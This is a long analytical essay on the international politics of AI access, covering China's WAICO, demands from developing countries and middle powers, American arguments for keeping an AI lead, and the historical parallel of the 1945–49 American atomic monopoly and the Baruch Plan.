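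Xi was milder still at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, which China hosted in Shenzhen. On 18 November 2026 he told business leaders that the region should "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and artificial intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Xi Jinping urges global unity in AI and trade* (2026). The speech was mainly about trade and growth. Business Standard's *Asia-Pacific must embrace open trade, fair growth, says Xi Jinping* quotes an analyst who noticed that Xi did not mention export controls, the chip designer Nvidia or the United States. Donald Trump was due to arrive that day, which may explain the tone. APEC makes no binding decisions in any case.

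### Developing countries: fairness and development

People in poor countries will live with the effects of AI whoever builds it. If AI makes workers more productive, the countries without it will fall further behind. If it replaces workers in call centres and clothing factories, poor countries will also lose the kinds of work that made other countries richer. Their people have as much at stake as anyone in California, yet these countries host hardly any of the world's data centres.

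Two demands follow from this. The first is for a seat where states make the rules. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres as saying at WAICO's launch that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern the technology. The second demand, which costs far more to meet, is for computing power, models and skilled people. Governments have agreed to much more on seats than on computing power, where they have agreed to very little.

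In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries. It passed without a vote and with American support. In it, member states encourage one another to help with training, infrastructure and technology on fair terms. It was probably easy to agree on because Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so a rich country that does nothing breaks no obligation.

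The leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic grouping that includes China and Russia, welcomed the resolution in September 2025, according to GMT8 Press (2025). The English text of their declaration, in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*, opens with a list of leaders from nine of the ten member states, leaving out India. The list includes no explanation, but India's absence is a reason not to treat the developing world as a bloc that China leads.

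India did join the July 2025 statement on AI by the leaders of BRICS, the group around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The leaders said the UN should be at the centre of AI governance and asked for access and capacity-building for developing countries, in accordance with each state's own laws. BRICS has no founding treaty and no means of enforcement, so this statement too is a political promise. China proposed WAICO about three weeks later, and Magliveras reports a suggestion that the organisation grew out of the BRICS statement.

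India's version puts more weight on computing power. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance is also about ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. A year later India hosted the summit in New Delhi where several leaders warned about concentrated power and wealth. Such summits produce declarations that no court can enforce. India has a more tangible programme at home, where the government uses its own budget to subsidise time on AI chips for Indian start-ups and researchers. No international body has a comparable budget to do this for the world.

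The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance comes closest to a permanent forum for all states. The General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts who are to report every year. The resolution requires the UN to convene the panel and hold the meetings, but it doesn't require governments to follow the panel's findings or share anything. Magliveras notes that neither body can produce binding regulation and that nobody is negotiating a UN treaty on AI. Still, the Dialogue's first session, in July 2026, gave small states an agreed set of figures on who has the computing power, which they can use in later negotiations.

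Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian diplomat asked for "fair, non-discriminatory, and affordable access" to AI technology, computing power and models at WAICO's first meeting, in Beijing in November 2026. The request combines two different demands. Non-discriminatory access is a right to buy on the same terms as everyone else, but most poor countries still couldn't pay if sellers granted it. Affordable access requires someone else to cover part of the price, and nothing in WAICO's agreement, as Magliveras describes it, obliges any member to do that.

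### Middle powers and the EU: dependence

A middle power can argue that its supplier's government can change policy much faster than the customer can switch suppliers. It doesn't have to claim that it has been treated unfairly or that its supplier is hostile. A tax office that has rebuilt its work around one model might need two years to move to another, while the American order of June 2026 cut off Anthropic's foreign customers the same day. Because both sides know that the supplier's government could cut off access, that government has leverage even if it never does so. It can ask for a higher price, a promise about Chinese equipment or a vote at the UN.

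Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, applied this to AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He said that Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (giant cloud companies). He has also looked for partners elsewhere. Business Standard reports that he and Xi met the day before Xi's speech in Shenzhen and agreed to cut tariffs on each other's goods, after strains in Canada's relationship with Trump.

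The EU is trying to reduce its dependence on foreign AI by building its own computing capacity. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At the prices given earlier for clusters of that size, the money would pay for roughly four to seven of them. These centres would protect Europe if a foreign cloud company withdrew its service, but not if chip sales were banned, because the chips would still mostly be American designs made in Taiwanese factories. *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* (2026), a column in La Verità, calls the United States and China Europe's two uncomfortable "technological mothers", and doubts that Europe can stop depending on them while it lacks chips, infrastructure and models of its own.

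One reply is that countries import oil, medicines and aircraft without demanding to make everything themselves. Mutual dependence can also restrain both sides, but most countries have nothing like ASML to bargain with. Countries can also buy oil from dozens of sellers and store it, whereas they can't stockpile access to a model on someone else's server, although they can keep downloaded weights.

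Of the three arguments, the one from dependence raises the concern that is easiest to address, because a second supplier, or a decent model running on the country's own computers, removes most of the threat even if the best AI stays abroad. A European government could therefore be content with an arrangement that left Togo no better off.

### Who shares, what, and who decides

| Question | China | Developing countries | Middle powers and the EU |
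|---|---|---|---|
| Who must share? | States that restrict exports; China's own help is voluntary | The leading states and their companies | Suppliers, by keeping to their terms; allies, with one another |
| What? | Chips on the open market, open-source models, training, standards | Computing power, models, skills and the money for them | Access that nobody can withdraw, and some capacity at home |
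| Who decides? | States, through the UN and WAICO | All states, with an equal say | Each state at home, like-minded groups abroad |
| Is a US–China duopoly acceptable? | Not in principle, but its proposals would not end one | No for the rules; useful when choosing a supplier | No, though safer than one supplier |

China and the developing countries agree about who should make decisions on AI and use much of the same language, but they want different things from the United States. China wants it to lift its controls on chip sales. That would help China immediately, because China has the money and engineers to use the chips. It would do less for most African countries, which are already allowed to buy more chips than they can pay for or power.

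A duopoly is awkward for China, because if every country has an equal right to develop AI, dominance by two countries is hardly better than dominance by one. Yet the Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in November 2026 that China and the United States, as leading powers in AI, can compete while also cooperating, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. This is a sensible message to send a rival, but it is also what a country would say if it were part of a duopoly.

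For countries other than the United States and China, a duopoly is tolerable only as long as the two leaders compete. A country cut off by one can turn to the other's models, which limits what either can demand of its customers. If the two governments agreed to restrict exports, perhaps for good safety reasons, other countries would lose that alternative. Such cooperation would make a war between the leaders less likely, but it might also leave everyone else facing what amounts to a single seller. The Malaysian prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said in a speech about trade in Shenzhen that bigger economies cannot impose their position on smaller ones. Small countries would have the same complaint about AI rules settled between Washington and Beijing.

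### Is China building its own centre of control?

Critics say China opposes an American monopoly in order to put itself at the centre. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, argues in CEIAS's collection that WAICO belongs to a pattern of parallel institutions under Beijing's leadership. He says these institutions spread "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine that each state controls the internet and information within its borders, without being bound in practice by international human rights law. Magliveras, who does not defend the UN's record on AI, also calls WAICO a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. WAICO is based in Shanghai, China keeps the treaty documents, and Chinese institutions will presumably supply most of what it offers.

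China replies that membership is open to all. After the ratification, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China welcomed more members and would run the organisation on the principle of joint consultation, Xinhua reports. Xie invited the United States by name. The agreement sets no test of a member's political system or values, which Tehran Times considers a strength and Caster would consider a weakness. An organisation that does not question its members about censorship attracts governments that want to avoid such scrutiny, but it also lets poor democracies get help without being lectured again.

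China risked little by inviting the United States, which is promoting Pax Silica and had no evident wish to join. The voting rules are better evidence that China does not seek control. If they work as written, 18 members could outvote China in a Council of 38, and a state that wanted control would normally have kept a veto. But the rules matter less if China pays for most of the projects, because members seldom vote against the country that funds their training centres. The Council can also limit membership, since new members need the approval of two-thirds of those voting.

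China's open-weight models also help its case, since Beijing can't switch off copies that others have downloaded. In CEIAS's collection, Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis and the think tank Bruegel, nevertheless argues that China is seeking dominance by trying to make open-weight systems the world's default and take market share from American firms. She says this would be a strange monopoly, because no one can charge a lasting premium when anyone can use the weights, and Chinese AI companies earn very little from impressive work.

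China could gain influence more slowly. Blablová expects Chinese norms to spread through infrastructure and models rather than through WAICO's documents, and she thinks the members may become a standing group of supporters for China at the UN. The 38 members make up about a fifth of the General Assembly. Their support would give China real power over rules, though much less than control over who may use AI. The United States and the EU seek the same kind of power through their own groupings.

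The strongest evidence against China comes from outside WAICO. China restricted its gallium exports in response to American chip controls, which can be read as self-defence. But it used a chokepoint when it had one, and it cited national security, a justification Xi rejects when Washington gives it. A government deciding whether to rely on Chinese AI should expect China to behave in roughly the same way if its models become as hard to replace as its gallium. They aren't yet, and the next test is whether Chinese companies still publish model weights once a Chinese model is the best in the world.

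## The argument for one country or alliance keeping the lead

China's use of its gallium suggests that a state with an advantage will use it, and many Americans conclude that their own country should have the advantage in AI. There are four main arguments for letting one country or alliance keep the lead. The first is that somebody will lead, and a democracy would do the least harm. The second is that a dangerous technology is less likely to be misused if fewer countries hold it. The third is that a leader that is far enough ahead can slow down for safety without losing its lead. The fourth is that a dominant power can provide order that benefits weaker countries. These arguments require the leader to have different amounts of power, and American policy doesn't follow neatly from any of them.

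### American policy

In 2024 Donald Trump told the YouTuber Logan Paul that AI was "going to happen" and that "we have to take the lead over China". He said little else about AI in that year's campaign, according to *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (Smith, 2025). His administration gave more detail in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which describes a race for "global dominance" in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits.

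The White House plans to export American chips, models, software and standards as a package to every country "willing to join America's AI alliance", reasoning that countries that can't buy from America will buy from its rivals. It plans to deny adversaries advanced chips. Allies that sell adversaries what America won't may face tariffs, or American export controls on foreign goods made with American technology. The White House also encourages open-weight models because it thinks they could become global standards. Nobody can recall these models once they are released, so it is accepting less control over access in return for influence over standards.

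Pax Silica is the diplomatic side of this policy. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington technology think tank ITIF, lists seven signatories at the launch in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories, and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on wider access to AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), the EU joined on 25 June. That was thirteen days after the American order that cut Europeans off from Anthropic's best models.

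The signatories of the declaration, printed in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, "endeavor to provide access" to the whole range of AI technology for trusted partners. This is a weak promise, and a partner that lost access could hardly enforce it. The signatories also agree to coordinate in keeping sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The text does not mention democracy, and the United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, took part in the launch summit. The State Department says the group is not about isolating others, according to Lokmat Times' *US forms Pax Silica with allies*. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), in an analysis of what India can expect from the group, notes that some observers call it a club whose members could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain.

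Trump put the policy more bluntly at the White House on 20 November 2026. "Whoever wins SI wins. Remember that," he said, using his abbreviation for "super intelligence", according to RedState's *Trump Has a Nasty Surprise for Big Tech* (2026). RedState is a partisan site, and the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Trump seeks to penalize US companies that build AI data centers abroad* does not include that line. But *AI slow down* (Kumari 2026), from Reuters, reports that he had already said "whoever wins AI wins" in September. Both accounts of the November briefing report his main announcement, "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He said he hadn't yet told his staff about it, and it was unclear how the government would enforce it.

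Such a tax would work against the Action Plan. An American company's data centre in Germany or India is one way for an ally to get American AI on its own soil, under its own courts and with its own electricity. If the tax kept those data centres in the United States, allies would depend on machines that Washington could control with a single order. This would move the United States from leading in AI towards monopolising access to it, though Trump seems to have been thinking about factories America had lost and data centres China might gain.

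A day earlier, he had said that he and Xi Jinping agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. Governments can compete and still agree on safety rules, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but "whoever wins" suggests a race with a finish line, and a government that believes it is in such a race has little reason to slow down before the end.

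### A democracy rather than an autocracy

Trump's remark to Logan Paul is a short version of an argument that others have developed more fully:

1. Powerful AI will arrive whatever any one country does.
2. The state that is ahead when it arrives will have great power over the others.
3. Elected governments are less likely than autocracies to abuse that power.
4. So democracies should make sure that one of them is ahead.

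Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, built a strategy on this argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries would do better to accept the offer than to compete.

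In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he argues that a balance of power is not enough. Each generation of AI can help to build the next, so the leader might pull away from everyone else, and he does not want that leader to be an authoritarian state. Even if the great powers stayed level, he fears a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with rival blocs unable to conquer one another and each bloc using AI to repress its own people. In his view, a democratic coalition with "predominance" could defend itself and limit what autocracies do with AI. China worries him most, because it combines strong AI with one-party rule and a surveillance state.

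Amodei's company competes with Chinese laboratories, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, just as Russia has a national interest in the opposite one. The second step of his argument needs more support than it usually gets. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. He doubts that a slightly better model would lead to military domination, because manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter.

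A defender could answer that even a modest chance that the first state with very powerful AI could dominate the rest is a good reason not to come second. This is a fair answer, but it supports keeping level with China almost as well as it supports staying ahead. Preferring a lead requires believing either that rivals can't stay level for long or, like Amodei, that democracies should be able to restrain autocracies as well as resist them.

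### Fewer holders

The second argument is that the risk of catastrophe grows with the number of holders. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous AI system has a 1 per cent chance each year of misusing it catastrophically or letting somebody steal it. The chance of at least one such event in a year is about 2 per cent with two holders and about 18 per cent with twenty, and the risk recurs every year.

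The problem remains even if everyone means well. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described one reason, which they called the unilateralist's curse. Ten careful laboratories might each have to decide whether to publish a method that could help someone make a virus. If nine decide against it but the tenth, which happens to have made the most optimistic estimate, publishes, the method becomes available despite the others' caution.

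The arithmetic leaves out how bad each misuse would be. Governments with better models could resist a terrorist group that had stolen one, but nobody could resist a sole holder that misused its AI. Going from twenty holders to one therefore removes many small risks and adds a large one. The calculation also treats all holders as equally risky, though adding Norway is presumably less dangerous than adding North Korea. The argument is a strong reason to keep the most dangerous capabilities away from reckless states and private groups, but a much weaker reason to prefer a single holder to three or four careful ones. The White House's support for open-weight models suggests that this argument is not the main reason for American policy.

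### Bostrom's single decision-maker

In a 2006 paper, Bostrom defined the extreme case, a "singleton", as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world government, a machine, or even a shared moral code with effective enforcement.

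A singleton, meaning a single decision-maker with no rivals, would be useful because competition causes some disasters. Two rivals may both prefer that neither builds a dangerous system, yet each does better by building it whatever the other does, so both build it. A promise to stop won't help if neither can check that the other keeps it. A singleton can decide not to build the system without worrying that a rival will.

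In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considered technologies that ordinary governments could not contain. He imagined a world where anyone could make a nuclear weapon from easily available materials, and argued that civilisation there would survive only with extremely effective policing. If the danger came from states rather than individuals, it would need a world authority strong enough to stop them.

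People who cite Bostrom in support of an American lead tend to leave out his conditions. Whether a singleton is good depends on its goals, and a bad one would have no competitor to correct it. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he proposed that anyone who develops superintelligence should do so only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. In 2019 he offered one reason in favour of a world authority, to be weighed against others, and warned that such an authority could become a global tyranny. A United States that dominated the world for its own benefit would meet his definition of a singleton but not his conditions, while a treaty body that could enforce its rules might meet both.

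### A margin to spend on safety

The third, more modest argument is that a developer well ahead of its rivals can take the time to test its AI systems and still finish first. A developer with a rival close behind may skip the tests to save time.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalised this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins the race, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

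Now suppose that the leader is ahead by Δ in capability and that everybody knows it:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ.
2. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.
3. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*.
4. So the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1.

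With a lead of 0.3 and complete enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent. Real races don't come with numbers like these, but the formula adds a point missing from the verbal argument. Because hostility makes the race more dangerous even as a lead makes it safer, a government that doubles its lead in ways that also double its rival's hostility gains no safety.

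The lead in the model is also measured against the nearest competitor, whatever country it is in. Being ahead of a company in Hangzhou gives OpenAI no time for testing if Anthropic, which is also in San Francisco, is only a few weeks behind. A national lead allows time for safety testing only if the companies in the leading country agree to slow down together, or their government makes them.

Amodei (2026) took up roughly this problem in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had come to believe that AI was improving faster than work on its risks was advancing, and wrote that developers must slow the pace, though progress would still seem fast. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination worldwide. As Kumari explains, he did not mean halting training.

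The new essay changes the purpose of the 2024 coalition, which was supposed to build quickly and gain an advantage over its adversaries. The coalition would now use part of that advantage to go more slowly. Its lead over China limits how long it can delay. If it were nine months ahead and China kept working, a nine-month delay would use up the whole lead. Amodei still wants democracies to stay ahead, so the delay would have to be shorter. The last step needs China's agreement, which may be hard to get because the same strategy sets out to contain China's government.

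Amodei's rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump refused. A lead gives its holder the chance to be careful, but a leader who thinks winning is everything will use the lead to get further ahead.

The physicist Max Tegmark makes the more basic objection that the entente is a delusion, because nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people. He argues that no country would control such an AI, including the first to build one. If he is right, a lead of a few months helps only if the control problem can be solved in that time.

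### Order from a dominant power

The fourth argument comes from the study of the world economy. In *The World in Depression* (1973), the economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and so long because no country stabilised the world economy. That would have meant keeping a market open for goods that no one else would buy, continuing to lend abroad in bad times and rescuing banks in a panic. Britain had done this before 1914 but could no longer afford to. The United States had the means to take over but was unwilling, and in 1930 Congress raised tariffs.

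Scholars later named the general idea hegemonic stability theory. Suppose keeping sea lanes safe would cost 10 and bring the world benefits of 40. A country with 2 per cent of world trade gains 0.8, so it won't pay and hopes somebody else will. A country with 40 per cent gains 16, so it will pay the whole cost, and the small country benefits without paying. On this theory, a very large power is valuable because it gains enough from what everybody needs to provide it out of self-interest.

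Robert Gilpin gave a harsher version in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). He argued that a dominant state supplies security and rules because it profits from them, but that the arrangement doesn't last because the costs of dominance grow and other states learn the leader's techniques. In the past, a great war usually settled who would write the next rules.

A leader in AI could supply comparable benefits. It could find and repair flaws in widely used software, watch for attempts to make new diseases, and test models for countries without their own laboratories. The signatories of Pax Silica speak of building an "economic security order". The group's name recalls the Pax Britannica, the relative peace of the century when Britain's navy dominated the seas.

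However, AI differs from a safe sea lane because its owner can easily exclude others. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in July the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding security flaws, and was using an OpenAI model in the meantime. A leader that can withhold a benefit can also use it to bargain. The political scientist Duncan Snidal made this criticism of the theory in 1985, adding that a few medium-sized states can sometimes jointly provide a public good without a hegemon. In 1984, Robert Keohane had argued that institutions can sustain cooperation after the hegemon that founded them declines.

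Unreliable supply also weakens the hegemon. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the State Department was expanding Pax Silica while its partners were dealing with the order against Anthropic, and while Chinese models were getting closer in quality to American ones at much lower prices. Kindleberger's stabiliser earned its position by lending in a panic, whereas an AI supplier that cuts off its customers when it is alarmed is acting more like Congress when it raised tariffs in 1930.

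### People outside the leading country

All four arguments depend on the leader behaving tolerably well, and the argument for a democratic leader gives a reason to expect that. But elections protect the people who vote in them, not people in other countries. The United States was a democracy when it helped overthrow elected leaders in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954, and Britain had a parliament throughout its rule of India. In November 2026 American voters punished the Republicans, partly over data centres in their own towns, according to WPXI, but Europeans who had lost their AI models in June had no vote in that election.

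Supporters of a democratic lead can argue that somebody will lead, that the alternative is the Chinese Communist Party, and that a free press and a change of government every few years at least make it possible to correct mistakes. This argument doesn't require America to be always benign. It is a good argument if China is the only alternative, but a poor one against a world with several capable states, or an American lead with binding promises to its partners.

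### Power without enforcers

The argument also assumes that the leader will remain a democracy. Governments have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Powerful AI may end authoritarian rulers' dependence on human enforcers, a point Anthropic used in May 2026 to explain why it fears a Chinese lead in AI.

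It would do so in a democracy as well. Amodei admits this. He writes that AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round the safeguards that stop it from using its army and spies against its own citizens, and that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode. He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and propaganda altogether, and he wants strict oversight of autonomous weapons so that a handful of people can't command an army of drones.

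His own company's dispute with the Pentagon soon tested such limits. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have let it effectively commandeer Anthropic's model, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*. The company could refuse, much as the KGB officers had, but the government could use the law to override its refusal.

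One reply is that courts, legislatures and elections still work, and the Republicans' defeat in November is some evidence of this. Another is that this danger exists in every country with powerful AI, so it is no special objection to one country or alliance leading. The second reply is only partly right, because in a world with several strong powers, citizens of a democracy that became a tyranny might still get help, refuge or at least honest news from abroad. If their own government dominated every other country, they would have nowhere to turn. The objection therefore counts much more against dominance than against a narrow lead.

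### How rivals respond

A declared bid for dominance worsens the security dilemma, and rivals may respond by building AI faster, or even with sabotage or war. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Chinese state media are suspicious even of proposals for restraint. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which called Amodei's plan to slow down an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

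Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, gave the usual reply that China's leaders do not want coexistence. He said they seek "run-the-table dominance" in the most critical technologies, so that the world depends on China without China depending on anyone. If so, American restraint would gain nothing, because China would race just as hard.

Even if Chhabra is right about what China wants, American behaviour could still matter. A government that hopes to win may accept second place if it is safe, and take desperate risks if it isn't. In the racing model, greater enmity makes the runner-up take more risks. The United States could keep its laboratories ahead without calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged" dominance, and it would lose very little by dropping the phrase. Rivals would still judge it mainly by what it did with chips and weapons.

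### Leading without monopolising

A country leads if its best AI is better than anyone else's. It can lead without having a monopoly, since dozens of other countries can own good models, just as the United States has the strongest air force but many other countries have air forces too.

The safety argument requires only a lead, provided that the leader uses it to slow down. Any number of other countries can have last year's models as long as none is about to overtake the leader. The argument for a democratic leader also requires only a lead if the aim is to avoid domination by an autocracy. Amodei's larger aim of containing autocracies requires far more, since a coalition can't restrain what China does at home just by having a somewhat better model.

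The argument about misuse is different, because a model that can help make a virus is dangerous whether or not a better one exists elsewhere. A lead doesn't prevent misuse, so the leader would have to keep others from having such models at all. The argument about hegemonic order requires more than a lead but less than a monopoly. The dominant power provides more order by sharing the technology, but others must depend on that power enough to accept its rules. Russian diplomats and European ministers complain about this dependence.

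An American government that relied only on the safety argument and the modest form of the democratic one could therefore concede a good deal to its critics and still be ahead. It could let allies run American models on their own computers, guarantee that it would not cut them off without notice, and release older models to everyone once those models had passed tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither argument supports a tax that keeps data centres at home if they would otherwise go to allies.

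## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the one clear case of a state holding a decisive new weapon alone, and the American government seriously discussed giving it up. Soviet complaints in those years were also much like Oreshkin's and Alimov's complaints about AI.

### Early advice to share control

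Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who advised the Anglo-American bomb project, wanted to tell the Soviet Union about the project before it succeeded. He raised the idea with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt that August. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), he proposed a full exchange of scientific information and some guarantee of common security, but had no plan for inspections or disposing of weapons. Churchill and Roosevelt turned him down in September and ordered checks to make sure he was not leaking secrets to Moscow.

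That same month, the American science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant predicted that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They also thought the United States could not monopolise the raw materials.

In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by James Franck, argued against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They thought few governments would believe, after a surprise attack, that America wanted to ban the weapon. The Franck Report instead recommended a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries. It also warned that secrecy would not protect the United States for long, because Soviet physicists had understood the basic science since 1940.

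Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, was the most senior official to argue for an agreement with Moscow, in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945). In July he had doubted that America could safely share the bomb with Russia while Russia remained a police state. By 11 September he had decided that America could not use the bomb as a lever to make Russia freer, and that Moscow would resent the attempt. He wrote that if America went on negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Russians would become more distrustful and work harder on their own bomb.

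Stimson wanted the United States to make Moscow a direct offer after consulting Britain. All three countries would stop developing and making bombs, America would lock away the ones it had, and nobody would use one unless all three governments agreed. He admitted that this might help the Russians get a bomb a little sooner. He did not want to start at the UN, because he thought the Soviets would not take a proposal from many small countries seriously. Alimov now argues the opposite about AI.

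Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office, the discussion strayed from Stimson's plan to the less popular question of whether to give away information about the bomb. The navy secretary, James Forrestal, called the bomb "the property of the American people". In polls that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets. Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, supported the proposal in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, but Truman never fully committed to it.

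### Britain loses access

Britain had started its bomb programme before the United States and then moved its experts into the American one. In secret agreements of 1943 and 1944, Roosevelt promised Churchill close cooperation that would continue after the war. Most members of Congress knew nothing of this when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it. Truman signed it on 1 August. The act put atomic energy under a civilian commission and made it a crime to pass secret atomic information to any foreign country, including Britain.

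In October 1946 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that he did not want any of his successors to be talked to the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one in October 1952. Congress relaxed its restrictions on sharing atomic information in 1954. It relaxed them again in 1958 to allow the exchange of weapons information with allies that had already made substantial progress by themselves, which restored Britain's access.

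### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission. To prepare the American position, Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, asked a group of experts for a plan. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the group's leading figure.

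The experts concluded that inspection alone would fail. A reactor that produces electricity also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb, so inspectors would have to watch every plant and guess what its owner intended. The experts proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own all the uranium and run all the dangerous plants itself. A country would then have no innocent reason to run such a plant, so an inspector who found one doing so would not need to prove what the plant was for.

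Countries could still run safer reactors under licence, with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it useless for bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible, though people believed at the time that it was. The Authority would also spread its plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory.

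Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the UN. Baruch kept the Authority but left more mining and refining to private companies, and he added punishment. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Acheson-Lilienthal report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate penalties. The speech he gave on 14 June 1946, printed in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), sets out roughly this sequence:

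1. Governments sign a treaty that creates the Authority and fixes the stages of its work.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. It takes over the management of every dangerous plant, and licenses and inspects the less dangerous ones.
4. Violators face fixed penalties, and no great power can use its UN veto to protect them.
5. Once all this works, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has and hands over its remaining know-how.

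Baruch defended the fourth step by arguing that the Security Council would be too slow if any of five governments could veto its decisions. He reckoned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the veto was worth fighting over, because the only real penalty for a great power would have been war, and no UN vote was needed to start or prevent one.

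### Gromyko's reply

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *RUSSIAN VIEWS ON ATOMIC ENERGY*, he said that the secret of atomic energy could not remain for ever with one country or group of countries. He proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Governments would destroy all existing bombs within three months and pass laws against violations within six. Two committees would then work on exchanging scientific information and preventing harmful uses. The veto would stay "in any circumstances".

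Only the United States had bombs to destroy, so the first obligation fell entirely on it. Gromyko said in July that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, and that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to Papers Past's *ATOMIC ENERGY*. But the Soviet Union could have vetoed any sanctions against itself.

Both governments said that they wanted a world without atomic bombs. They disagreed about the order in which to create it.

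| | Baruch's order | Gromyko's order |
|---|---|---|
| First step | International control of uranium and plants | A ban, with all bombs destroyed in three months |
| Later step | The United States gives up its bombs | Committees work out how to prevent misuse |
| More exposed in between | The Soviet Union | The United States |
| Great-power veto on punishment | No | Yes |

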